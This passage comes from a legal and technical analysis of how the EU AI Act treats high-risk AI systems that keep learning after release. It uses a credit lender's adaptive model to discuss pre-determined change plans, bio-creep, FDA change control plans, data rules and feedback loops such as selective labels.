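In the Act as published (European Union, 2024), the exception covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. A change to such a system and its performance is exempt from reassessment if the provider pre-determined it "at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and included it in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that moment. Recital 18 of the 2026 amendment, which explains the changes to Article 43, does not mention any change to this exception. Like the duty to reassess, the exception has practical effect only once the high-risk rules apply.

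Point 2(f) requires "a detailed description of pre-determined changes to the AI system and its performance". The provider must also describe the technical solutions that keep the system compliant while it changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail is enough.

The word "initial" means that a provider must write its plan by the time of the first assessment. If the lender decides in 2029 to let the model use rent payments, which the plan did not mention, the exception does not cover the change. If the change is a substantial modification, the lender needs a new assessment and can attach a new plan to it. In the meantime, the lender may be stricter than its plan.

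### What the exception adds to the definition

The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, so the exception for systems that continue to learn looks redundant. The overlap arose during drafting. In the Commission's proposal of April 2021, any change that affected compliance was a substantial modification, even if it was planned, so learning systems needed an exception. The legislators later added "not foreseen or planned" to the definition but kept the exception.

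The overlap allows two readings of the exception. It may be a safe harbour, in which case a provider that meets its conditions is certain to be exempt, and one that does not can still argue that it planned the change within the meaning of Article 3(23). Or it may be a special rule for learning systems, under which only documented, pre-determined changes count as planned.

Suppose the lender's assessment contains one sentence on the subject: "The model will adapt to new repayment data every night." In a sense, the lender has then foreseen every update. The lender can argue that the sentence exempts them all if the exception is only a safe harbour, but it exempts none if the exception is a special rule. The wording supports the safe harbour reading, because Article 43(4) lists changes that are exempt without declaring that all others are not. But it would be odd if one vague sentence exempted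 more than a careful plan does. Article 3(23) itself probably requires more than a prediction, because the provider must have foreseen the change in a conformity assessment. That assessment is a process of demonstrating compliance, which the lender's sentence does not do.

### Which systems "continue to learn"

Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The lender's tree, which is updated every night, clearly fits this description. A script that refits the model every month and swaps in the new version if it passes a fixed set of tests also fits, even though the retraining is periodic, because no one makes a decision along the way.

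The case for using the continued-learning exception is weaker when a data scientist refits the model by hand, tries six model types and picks the best, because a person is changing the system. The provider would then have to rely on the general rule that planned changes are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the exception as covering any modification that the provider defined in advance, whether a person or the system makes it. CERRE gives online learning from user interactions or feedback as its example. The distinction has little effect for a provider that documents its retraining properly, since both the exception and the general rule depend on the initial assessment.

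A lender might also have a credit officer approve each night's update in the morning. The learning is still automatic, and the officer only decides whether to use the result. Read very literally, the recital would no longer apply because the adaptation is not fully automatic, which would penalise the lender for adding a safeguard.

A fixed model that draws on a growing set of records is harder to classify. Suppose the lender estimates each applicant's risk as the share of defaults among the 500 most similar past borrowers. The program has no parameters to train and its formula never changes, but 1,000 more borrowers are added to its records every night. If the records show 18 defaults among an applicant's 500 most similar borrowers in January and 26 in June, the estimate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, and a lender with a 5% limit now refuses the loan. The system has adapted how it carries out its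 function, so it continues to learn in the recital's sense. The same is true of a hiring tool that uses an unchanging language model but looks up recruiters' past decisions as examples.

A workable rule is to count stored data as memory of this kind only if records about other people can change an applicant's result. If an applicant reports a pay rise and gets a better score, the system has only received a new input.

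### Can a provider pre-determine a change it has not seen?

The lender cannot know in 2027 how its borrowers' repayments in 2029 will change the model. The main uncertainty in Article 43(4) is whether the lender can still "pre-determine" those changes, and the text supports two readings.

On a strict reading, the provider has to specify the changes themselves. The exception covers "changes", not methods of producing them, and Recital 128 requires the provider to have assessed them, which is difficult for a version that does not exist yet. On a procedural reading, the provider only has to specify how changes come about: the update method, the permitted data, the limits, the tests and the conditions for going back to an earlier version.

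Some adaptive systems can satisfy even the strict reading. A provider could test five models before release and let the system switch between them as conditions change. Or the lender could freeze its tree and let the system learn only a single correction that raises or lowers everyone's estimated risk together. If the correction may multiply the odds of default by 0.61 to 1.65, an applicant whose estimated risk is 3.6% can end up between 2.2% and 5.8%. The lender can test the whole range in advance, including how many men and women it would refuse at each end.

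The full Hoeffding tree has too many possible forms to assess in advance. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a tree that tests three of them for each applicant can take about 758 million forms, not counting differences in the risk figures in its leaves. The strict reading would therefore exclude most of the systems named in the exception.

Annex IV also supports the procedural reading. It refers to technical solutions to ensure continuous compliance, which a provider would hardly need if it had already tested every possible version. CERRE similarly holds that online learning can fall outside the substantial modification regime if the provider anticipated and assessed the performance changes, and if they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI*, a 2023 commentary by von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn on the draft Act, suggested that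 the exception might open a path to certifying continuous learning. That suggestion makes sense only if a provider can describe a method instead of its results.

The procedural reading also has a weakness: a lender could perfectly follow a procedure such as "retrain every night on all repayments" and end up with a terrible model. Both Article 43(4) and Annex IV mention the system's performance alongside the system, so describing the method alone should not be enough. The provider also needs to set limits on performance, which it can do by fixing in advance the lowest measured performance at which it will release a version. This doesn't guarantee how the model will perform on future borrowers, but concept drift prevents a provider with a frozen model from guaranteeing that either.

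### A change plan for the lender

The plan below follows the procedural reading with such limits. Its figures are invented, and the Act prescribes none. "Ranking accuracy" is the chance that the model rates a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. Random guessing would score 50%, and the lender's model scored 78% at its conformity assessment.

| Part of the plan | What the lender commits to |
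|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Nightly updates to the tree's counts and questions, using the 20 assessed attributes. No new attributes, and no change to the error probability δ, the tie threshold or the 5% risk limit |
| Permitted data | Twelve-month repayment results of the lender's own consumer loans. A batch with fewer than 500 results, or with twice the usual share of defaults, waits for inspection |
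| Test data | One result in five never enters training. The test uses the last 90 days of these results |
| Overall floor | Ranking accuracy of at least 76% |
| Group floors | Ranking accuracy of at least 73% for women, for men, for under-35s and for everyone older. In each group, predicted defaults must be between 80% and 125% of actual defaults |
| Comparison with other versions | On the same test data, at most one point below the assessed model and at most one point below any version released since |
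| Speed limit | On a fixed file of 10,000 old applications, at most 2% of decisions may change in one night. Above that, a credit officer decides |
| Release | The lender updates a copy, which replaces the live model only after passing every test |
| Rollback | If the live model falls below a floor, the lender restores the newest snapshot that passes on current data. If none passes, staff decide applications by hand |

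The test pools 90 days of results because the 200 that the lender sets aside each night include only about seven defaults, which is far too few. Ninety nights give 18,000 loans with about 650 defaults, but the measured ranking accuracy still has a margin of error of about two points. The margin is about three points for women or men alone, which is one reason the group floors are lower.

The speed limit is for the jumps that occur when a leaf splits. If a leaf holds 4% of applicants and a fifth of them are heavily indebted, a split that pushes this fifth over the risk limit changes 0.8% of decisions, and the update goes ahead. If the leaf holds a quarter of applicants, the same split changes 5% of decisions, and an officer has to look at the update first.

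Restoring an old snapshot works well after a faulty batch of data, but poorly against drift. If rising interest rates have made the lender's current model inaccurate, last month's model is probably worse. The plan therefore allows a snapshot to be restored only if it passes its tests on current data, and staff take over if none does.

The two readings of "pre-determined" lead to different results when a failure is discovered late. Suppose a version passes every test in March 2029, but repayments a year later show that its ranking accuracy on the people it scored was 72%. On the strict reading, its performance was outside what the lender had pre-determined, so the lender may have used an unassessed system for a year without knowing it. On the procedural reading, the update followed the plan and remains exempt, though the lender must still take corrective action under Article 20. The procedural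 result seems fairer, because the lender could not have known. If such failures kept happening, however, they would show that the lender's test was bad, and an authority could reasonably conclude that the original assessment had demonstrated little.

A plan also covers only the provider's own system. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the rating to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But if it moves 50 patients from high risk to low, the ward system will monitor them less closely. That system's provider tested it with the old ratings,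 so its performance may suffer even though no one has modified it.

### Small losses that add up

The comparison row of the plan deals with gradual loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender only required each update to be at most one point worse than the version before it. Ten updates could then lower the ranking accuracy from 78% to 68%, and after 28 the model might do no better than chance, even though every update had passed its test.

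Drug regulators know this effect as "bio-creep". A company can often get a new drug approved by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the last one approved, quality can decline a little with every approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same would happen to medical software under automatic approval rules.

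Their simulated software sorted patients into ill and healthy. They measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Because test data are limited, the approval rule had to rely on a statistical test, which sometimes lets an unacceptable version through.

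In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each version. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before it, but after ten approvals both measures would be 6.25 points lower. A rule that compared each proposal only with the current version consistently produced this gradual decline, known as bio-creep.

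Comparing every version with the original is the obvious remedy, but it did poorly in a simulation by Feng and colleagues, where proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. It had the worst error rate and the worst average performance of the rules they compared, and behaved much like a rule that approves everything. Once a model has improved a great deal, the original is too easy to beat. If the lender's model had climbed from 78% to 84%, a comparison with the original alone would accept a fall to 77%. Comparing with the current version gave the best average performance in this simulation, so that rule can do well when proposals are mixed, even though it failed against steady decline.

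The rules that kept bio-creep under control in the first simulation compared each proposal with all the versions approved so far. One of them works as follows:

1. The software's maker proposes a new version, and the rule tests it only on data collected afterwards.
2. The rule compares it with the oldest approved version, then with the next, and so on up to the current one. It stops at the first comparison that the new version fails.
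3. Each proposal uses up part of a fixed budget for errors. In the simulations, the rule could make at most 0.2 bad approvals on average within a window of 15 rounds.
4. When a proposal is old enough to leave the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. Without a window, the budget would eventually run out and the rule would approve almost nothing.

An error budget matters because the more often the lender tests updates, the more bad ones it will pass by mistake. If it tested a slightly unacceptable update every night, with a 5% chance of passing it, it would release about 18 such updates a year. The plan above has no error budget. It also compares each update with all released versions, and with nightly releases there would soon be hundreds of them. The lender could reduce both problems by letting a copy of the system learn every night and releasing the result once a month.

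A more basic difficulty for a lender is that Feng and colleagues proved their guarantees for a constant population, while the usual reason for having an adaptive system is that the data distribution changes. They recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using the rules. They also note that when the ranking changes often, it is hard even to define a bad approval, because a version that looks bad this month may do very well the next. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and calls for other methods where they do not.

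When data drifts, "comparing with the original" can also mean comparing the update with either the original model's score at assessment or its score on current data. Suppose the original scored 78% at its assessment but, after interest rates rise, scores only 71% on current loans, while the updated model scores 75%. The update is three points below the original's old score but four points above its current one. The comparison on current data shows that the update did no harm, but the system is still no longer good enough because it falls below the fixed floor of 76%. The lender's plan needs both checks, so the lender has to keep a working copy of the assessed model to test on current data.

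In the periodic check that CERRE suggests, the provider would reassess whether a series of small updates had together amounted to a substantial modification. CERRE adds that the benefit has to be weighed against the extra burden on providers, for which it gives no figure. The burden would vary a lot between providers. The lender already has the snapshot and the test data and could probably do the comparison in a few days, while a vendor whose hiring tool learns separately at twelve retailers would have to repeat it for each one.

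The backstop may be less new than it sounds. The test in Article 3(23) is what the provider foresaw in the *initial* conformity assessment, so the natural comparison is with the system as assessed rather than its previous version. On that view, ten losses of one point are already a ten-point departure from what the lender assessed. A periodic check would mainly set a date by which providers have to notice that departure.

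### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the US, has the most experience with plans of this kind. Its rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same, and manufacturers generally have to make a new submission for significant changes. In 2019 the FDA proposed the "predetermined change control plan" for software that learns, and in 2022 Congress gave such plans a legal basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer can change an approved device without a new submission if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

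FDA issued its current nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form in August 2025. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The same article says a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning" and does not cover new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The lender's plan has counterparts to the description and the protocol but no impact assessment. Adding one would improve the plan, for example by assessing what happens to young applicants if the tree starts to split on length of employment.

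*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how a manufacturer used such a plan to retrain Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. FDA had authorised the plan together with the original device. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient could appear in both the training and the test data. For subgroups of patients, the new version could not be worse than the previous one by more than an allowed margin.

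This is periodic retraining of a locked model, which is much easier to control than nightly learning. The overall targets are fixed, so repeated updates cannot lower them. But subgroup performance is compared with the previous version, the rule that led to bio-creep in the first simulation by Feng and colleagues. One update does little harm, but a manufacturer that planned many would benefit from setting fixed minimums for subgroups too.

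Few manufacturers have such plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023. Public documents listed the planned modifications for 90% of the plans and described a protocol for 83%, but mentioned an impact assessment for only 72%.

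Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that no one has identified yet. Some manufacturers may not need a plan, because their models stay locked or their changes are too small to require a new submission. European regulators have only a few dozen American examples to learn from, and probably very few of these involve a model that learns by itself.

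The main difference from the AI Act is that FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale and can demand tighter limits. Under the Act, the lender writes, assesses and applies its own plan, and an authority may not read it until something has gone wrong. A provider in that position has an incentive to choose loose limits, because the higher it sets each floor, the more easily the system can fall below it and lose the exception.

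### Medical devices in the EU

Manufacturers of medical devices in the EU do face an outside check, but they must also follow both EU device law and the AI Act. Von Mühlenen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that device law certifies AI in a fixed state, and that notified bodies had to review retrained systems that had changed substantially. They expected the AI Act's exception to reduce the number of reviews.

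That has happened only in part. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' device authorities, addressed the question in joint guidance with the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the Commission announced on 19 June 2025 (the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025)). RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that the guidance confirms that the AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes applies to medical AI. But the consultancy OpenRegulatory stresses in its *MDCG 2025-6* that a manufacturer must still assess each change separately under the AI Act and under device law.

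Medical device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's exception for changes planned in advance. It controls changes mainly through notified bodies and the manufacturer's quality management system, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A hospital scanner that retrains itself within a documented plan could therefore be exempt under the AI Act while its notified body still wants to review the new version under device law. The exception would then spare the manufacturer only the work that the AI Act added.

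The 2026 amendment also requires bodies that apply for designation as notified bodies under the AI Act to specify which types of system they want to assess, using codes in a new Annex XIV. "AI systems that learn from their environment" have their own code, AIH 0205. The manufacturer of a learning device may therefore need a notified body designated for that code, and competent bodies are already in short supply. The annex does not make clear whether a model that learns only from stored patient records is learning from its environment.

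### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation has its own term for adaptive systems. As CERRE notes, it lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. An example would be a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes close and keeps learning to recognise people. Such components are also in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, so the manufacturer must involve a notified body.

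The exception in Article 43(4) will not apply directly to this camera system. Machinery is now in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2(2), as amended in 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in that section, not including Article 43. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and four further articles, on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents, but not Article 43. The high-risk requirements do include technical documentation, including a description of pre-determined changes. A machine maker may therefore have to describe its planned changes in detail without having the exception that gives the description its legal effect under the AI Act.

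This should cause little trouble, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification in Article 3(16) also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. The threshold is higher too, since a change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and must make certain new protective measures necessary.

The Machinery Regulation is stricter about what a machine may learn. Point 1.2.1 of its Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. This restricts the result of learning, regardless of the procedure the manufacturer has written down. The camera system may learn to recognise people in unfamiliar work clothes, as long as it does not learn to let the arm come dangerously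 close to them. These rules apply from 20 January 2027, about eighteen months before the new AI requirements must apply.

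## Data collected in use, and outputs that return as training data

The lender's change plan lets the model learn from twelve-month repayment results. At the conformity assessment, the lender has no results for any loan that the new system will approve, so most of the data that shape the model arrive afterwards. The Act's data rules suit a simpler process, in which a provider collects data, trains and tests a system on them, and then releases it.

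### Four kinds of data

The adopted text from the Council of the European Union defines each kind of data by its use. These definitions already apply, but the requirements in Articles 10 and 15 take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

| Kind of data | Use | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, Article 3(29) | Fitting the system's learnable parameters | Results that change the tree's questions and counts |
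| Validation data, Article 3(30) | Evaluating the trained system and tuning its learning process and non-learnable parameters | Results that help to choose the tie threshold |
| Testing data, Article 3(32) | Independently confirming the expected performance before release | Results set aside for the conformity assessment |
| Input data, Article 3(33) | Producing an output | An applicant's income and debts |

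Only the definition of testing data has a time limit, which is the system's release. A repayment result used to test the tree in 2029 is not testing data, because the system was released two years earlier, though a result used to update the tree that year is training data. The quality rules of Article 10 cover only training, validation and testing data. Read literally, they would not cover the results used each night to decide whether an update goes live.

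The best way to close the gap is to treat those results as validation data. They are used to evaluate a trained model, and using them to accept or reject updates arguably tunes the learning process. Article 3(31) also allows validation data to be part of the training set, "as a fixed or variable split", which suits a test set that moves forward every night.

The rules are harder to apply to a system that estimates risk by looking up similar past borrowers. It has no parameters to fit, so its growing store of records may not count as training data. Under Article 10(6), a system developed without training techniques has to meet the quality rules only for its testing data. The lender's stored records could then be exempt from those rules, although they determine every score. But many engineers would call storing the records a form of training, and an authority would have good reason to agree.

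### Five records under test-then-train

People who work with data streams often use each record twice. In test-then-train evaluation, the model predicts a record's outcome before learning from that record. For the lender, a record is input data on the day of the application. When the outcome arrives a year later, the current model estimates the risk again from the stored application. The lender compares this estimate with the outcome and only then updates the model.

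Suppose a leaf of the tree holds 20 past borrowers, of whom 2 defaulted. The model's estimate is the share of defaults. Five results arrive one after another, each counted as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the result.

| Record | Estimate before | Result | Squared error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | Repaid | 0.010 | 9.5% |
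| 2 | 9.5% | Defaulted | 0.819 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 13.6% | Repaid | 0.019 | 13.0% |
| 4 | 13.0% | Repaid | 0.017 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% | Repaid | 0.016 | 12.0% |

The average error is 0.176. If the lender had trained on all five records first and then tested the final model on them, the average would have been 0.166. The second figure is lower only because the model had already learned from the answers.

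Test-then-train tests and trains on every record, whereas the lender's plan reserves one result in five for testing. But the test-then-train average covers five slightly different models, none of which is the final one. To decide whether tonight's candidate may go live, a provider still needs records that the candidate has not learned from. The running average is more useful for tracking the system's performance over months.

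Neither method is fully independent. The model was not trained on the five results, but earlier versions of it selected the borrowers.

### Can future data be "representative"?

Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, with as few errors and gaps as the provider can manage. Where applicable, their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For the lender, these people are applicants, half of whom never become borrowers.

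Article 10 is better read as covering the nightly batches a system learns from after release, because they fit the definition of training data. A provider could argue that the article stops applying at release, since Article 10(1) refers to data on which systems are "developed". But that reading would allow a provider to train a model on 10,000 excellent records and then let it learn from any data at all.

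At release, the lender has already granted the loans whose results will arrive over the next year, so it can compare those borrowers with its current applicants before any results come in. It cannot know the results or who will apply later, so for those it can only show that it has a procedure for dealing with unsuitable data. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides verification into controls, which concern procedures and documents, and tests, which measure behaviour. For future data, a provider can offer only controls and tests of whether those controls work on simulated batches.

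Checks on each batch catch large faults. At a default rate of 3.6%, a night's 1,000 results should include about 36 defaults, give or take 12. The plan holds back a batch with 72, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. But suppose that 20 borrowers in each batch belong to a small group whose default rate rises from 10% to 18%. The group's nightly defaults rise from 2 to 3.6 on average, which no check on one batch can distinguish from chance. Combining thirty nights would reveal the rise, with about 108 defaults in the group instead of 60. Batch checks can also block data the model needs. If a recession doubles the default rate, the plan holds back every batch and the model stops learning until someone intervenes.

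A limit on what the model may learn works regardless of what the data contain, so the lender can demonstrate its effect before release. For example, the limit might stop any leaf's estimate from changing by more than one percentage point a month. A faulty batch could then do little damage, but the model would take eight months to follow a real rise from 10% to 18%.

The lender can test every version of the model on a fixed reference set of old loans with known results. A sudden fall in accuracy suggests that the last update made the model worse. But as the economy changes, a model that has adapted correctly may also do worse on the 2026 loans, so the test works better as a warning than as a condition for release.

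*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit pipeline built on language-model agents in which only the harness, the software around the model, may change. Each proposed change must avoid losses on one set of cases and pass on held-out cases. These tests admitted no bad changes in the experiment, but the paper calls this a weak test of the method.

None of these safeguards reveals that the lender's batches contain no refused applicants. A reference set of old loans has the same gap.

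### The duty to deal with feedback loops

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it "as far as possible", and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis of fairness in the Act, contrasts this rule on outputs with Article 10's rules on inputs and stresses that the output rule applies only to systems that keep learning.

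A provider that retrains its model by hand once a year might therefore fall outside Article 15(4), even if the model's outputs return as training data in the same way. Article 10(2)(f) covers much of this gap because it requires providers to examine their data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", regardless of how the model learns.

The word "input" is also ambiguous. If it meant only input data as defined in Article 3(33), the rule would cover a refusal that appears in an applicant's credit file and lowers her next score, but not a refusal that keeps her repayment out of the training data. That would exclude the most obvious feedback loop in a learning system, so "input" should include training data, and an output should count as influencing that data even when the effect is a missing record.

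The phrase "as far as possible" must have limits, because a lender could eliminate its feedback loop by accepting every applicant but would soon go bankrupt. Recital 64 requires measures to be proportionate and effective and to take account of the state of the art, which leaves room to weigh the burden of a remedy against the harm of the loop.

### How a wrong refusal preserves itself

Suppose the lender has only 100 past loans to self-employed applicants under 30 from which to estimate their default rate. Their true rate is 4%, below the 5% limit. Under the binomial distribution, there is still about a 21% chance that 6 or more of the 100 defaulted, which would put the estimate above the limit and lead the lender to refuse the whole group. Among 50 such groups, the lender would wrongly refuse ten or eleven on average.

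Once the lender refuses loans to a group, it receives no more results from that group's members. The estimate therefore stays at 6%, however many nightly updates the tree receives.

Further lending corrects the opposite mistake, which is to accept a group whose default rate is too high. A group with a true rate of 6% has about a 44% chance of showing 5 or fewer defaults in its first 100 loans, in which case the lender accepts it. After another 1,000 loans the estimate will very probably be close to 6%, and the lender will stop lending to the group. The errors that persist as the system learns are therefore the ones that harm applicants.

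Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which records get a label. The lender's tests don't expose it. The plan compares predicted with actual defaults in each group, but the lender observes defaults only among people it accepted, so it has no actual defaults to compare for a group it refuses entirely.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues found a similar trap in predictive policing in 2018. In their model, each ball in an urn stands for one of two districts, and each draw decides where the next patrol goes. Every crime the patrol discovers adds a ball for that district. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, summarise the result: if only discovered crimes count, even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends all patrols to one district. The lender's trap is less dynamic,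 but both arise because the system collects evidence only where it already acts.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Predictions can also alter what happens to people. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for this in 2020. In the notation of Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, repeated retraining follows the rule

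θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[L(y, f_θ(x))], with (x, y) drawn from D(θₜ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L measures the error of a prediction, and D(θₜ) is the data distribution that the current model helps to produce. Each new model is the best fit to data that its predecessor influenced.

Imagine that the lender charges riskier borrowers more interest and that higher instalments cause some of them to default. One group would have a default rate of 3% at the basic interest rate, and every point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points. A model trained before the surcharge predicts 3%, and 4.2% default. The next model predicts 4.2%, and 4.68% default. The predictions settle at 5%, where 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. (If each predicted point added more than one point of real risk, they would not settle at all.)

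At 5% the model is perfectly accurate and passes every test, yet the surcharge causes two of every five defaults in the group. Retraining no longer changes the model, because its predictions already account for the effect they have on borrowers. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) calls this stability. The outcome can still be bad for the lender or its borrowers when the model is stable.

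A successful warning can also make later training data misleading, because it prevents the event it predicted and the records then suggest that the person was never in danger. Developers in Scotland faced this problem with a score for the risk of emergency hospital admission. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see the previous version of the score and might act on it. A replacement trained on the resulting records may underestimate the risk for the patients whom the doctors helped.

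### Experiments on updating deployed models

In 2020, Adam and colleagues simulated a feedback loop in a model that predicted which patients would die, using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. They assumed that if the model wrongly predicted a death, doctors would switch the patient to palliative care and the patient would die, so the mistake would become a true label in the next training set. A model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997 when there was no loop, but did worse than the unchanged model when there was one.

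The simulation also shows that a floor on ranking accuracy, such as the 76% in the lender's plan, can miss a rise in false alarms. In a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the share of false alarms kept rising over 50 updates while ranking accuracy stayed level. The model rated more and more patients as likely to die, but their order by risk hardly changed. Online updates that used only the newest batch were the most vulnerable.

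Adam and colleagues (2022) varied the design to find out what makes the feedback loop worse. They trained models on patients from 1996 to 1998, then tested each version on the following year's patients before updating it (test-then-train in yearly batches). They also used two other data sets, on income and credit risk. They ran five models, from logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers, each with ten random starts.

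- **Threshold.** The cut-off with the best initial balance between missed cases and false alarms produced 19% false alarms on the hospital data and 36% on the credit data. A more cautious cut-off for the hospital, with 9% false alarms, gave better average performance after 2002.
- **Complexity.** At 10% false alarms, the size of the model made no clear difference. At 20%, large networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because they could fit the false labels.
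- **Memory.** On the income data, the researchers updated the model after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 records. Frequency made no significant difference if the model kept all its old data, but frequent updates did significantly more harm if it discarded them.
- **Cleaning.** On the credit data, none of the three methods for finding corrupted labels beat random guessing.

Forgetting old data helps the lender's model follow concept drift, but it also removes the records that the model's own errors have not influenced. The original Hoeffding tree keeps its counts and so retains some protection against those errors, while the later version, which replaces ageing branches, loses part of that protection.

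These simulations are worst cases because they assume that every false alarm changes the outcome. That assumption also fits lending poorly, because a refused applicant produces no label rather than a false one. It does fit lenders that use "reject inference" (filling in assumed outcomes for refused applicants) if they take those outcomes from the model itself. It fits hiring tools better still. If recruiters never open the application ranked 300th, the tool records that they did not choose it, and training on that record reinforces the low ranking.

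Evidence from a model in real use suggests slower damage. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since October 2020. Its retraining simulations were based on a survey of clinicians and a review of charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Here the loop came from successful alerts, which made sick patients look like false alarms. Each retraining reduced ranking accuracy by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Retraining without the patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may reduce the effect.

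Retraining can still be the right choice. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with no retraining over several years and found average squared errors of 0.113 and 0.123 respectively. But this was a simulation of a model that had not yet guided any care, so it measured the benefit of fresh data without the harm a feedback loop could do. Models can even benefit from learning from their own outputs. In *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020), models that retrained on their own carefully selected predictions generally beat models that did not update. Article 15(4) fits this mixed evidence reasonably well, because it requires providers to control feedback loops but does not outright ban learning from a system's own outputs.

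### What it costs to break the loop

The cleanest remedy for selective labels is to accept a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If the lender accepts 1% of its 1,000 daily refusals, it gains 3,650 loans a year that show whether such applicants repay. Each loan must count 100 times in training because it represents 100 such applicants.

Suppose a default costs the lender €3,800 and a repaid loan earns €200, so the lender breaks even at a 5% risk of default. If the refused applicants have an average risk of 12%, each random loan loses €280 on average, and the yearly loss is about €1 million. About 440 of these borrowers would default, which would have consequences for them too. If the lender samples only people with an estimated risk of 5% to 9%, averaging 7%, the loss falls to about €290,000. The lender is also most likely to have refused these applicants by mistake.

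The information arrives slowly. A group that makes up 2% of refusals would receive 73 random loans a year under the first scheme. If the group's true default rate were 4%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, far too wide to show that the group belongs below the limit. Even 365 loans would leave a margin of two points.

Random acceptance also has legal and practical limits. Article 18(6) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, allows a loan only if the creditworthiness assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations. An applicant with a 7% risk of default probably meets this test, but one with a 60% risk does not. In medicine, Adam and colleagues rejected randomisation because clinicians would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently. Refused applicants might likewise object that similar applicants were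 accepted, although the lender could answer that it would otherwise refuse them all.

Credit bureaus are a cheaper source of data on refused applicants. Some of these applicants borrow elsewhere, and their repayments may show whether the refusal was a mistake. But those loans have different terms, and there are no repayments to observe for people whom every lender refuses.

For the hiring tool, blind review is more practical. Recruiters could rate a random 5% of applications before they see the ranking, and the vendor could train on those ratings. For 1,000 applications, this means 50 reviews, which take about four hours at five minutes each. Adam and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals, where clinicians would record their opinion before and after seeing the prediction.

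A provider can also model how people respond to its predictions and correct for this. Doing so requires data on every intervention. Liley and colleagues warn that such solutions restrict online and frequently updated systems, so the lender may have to update its model less often to control the feedback loop.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

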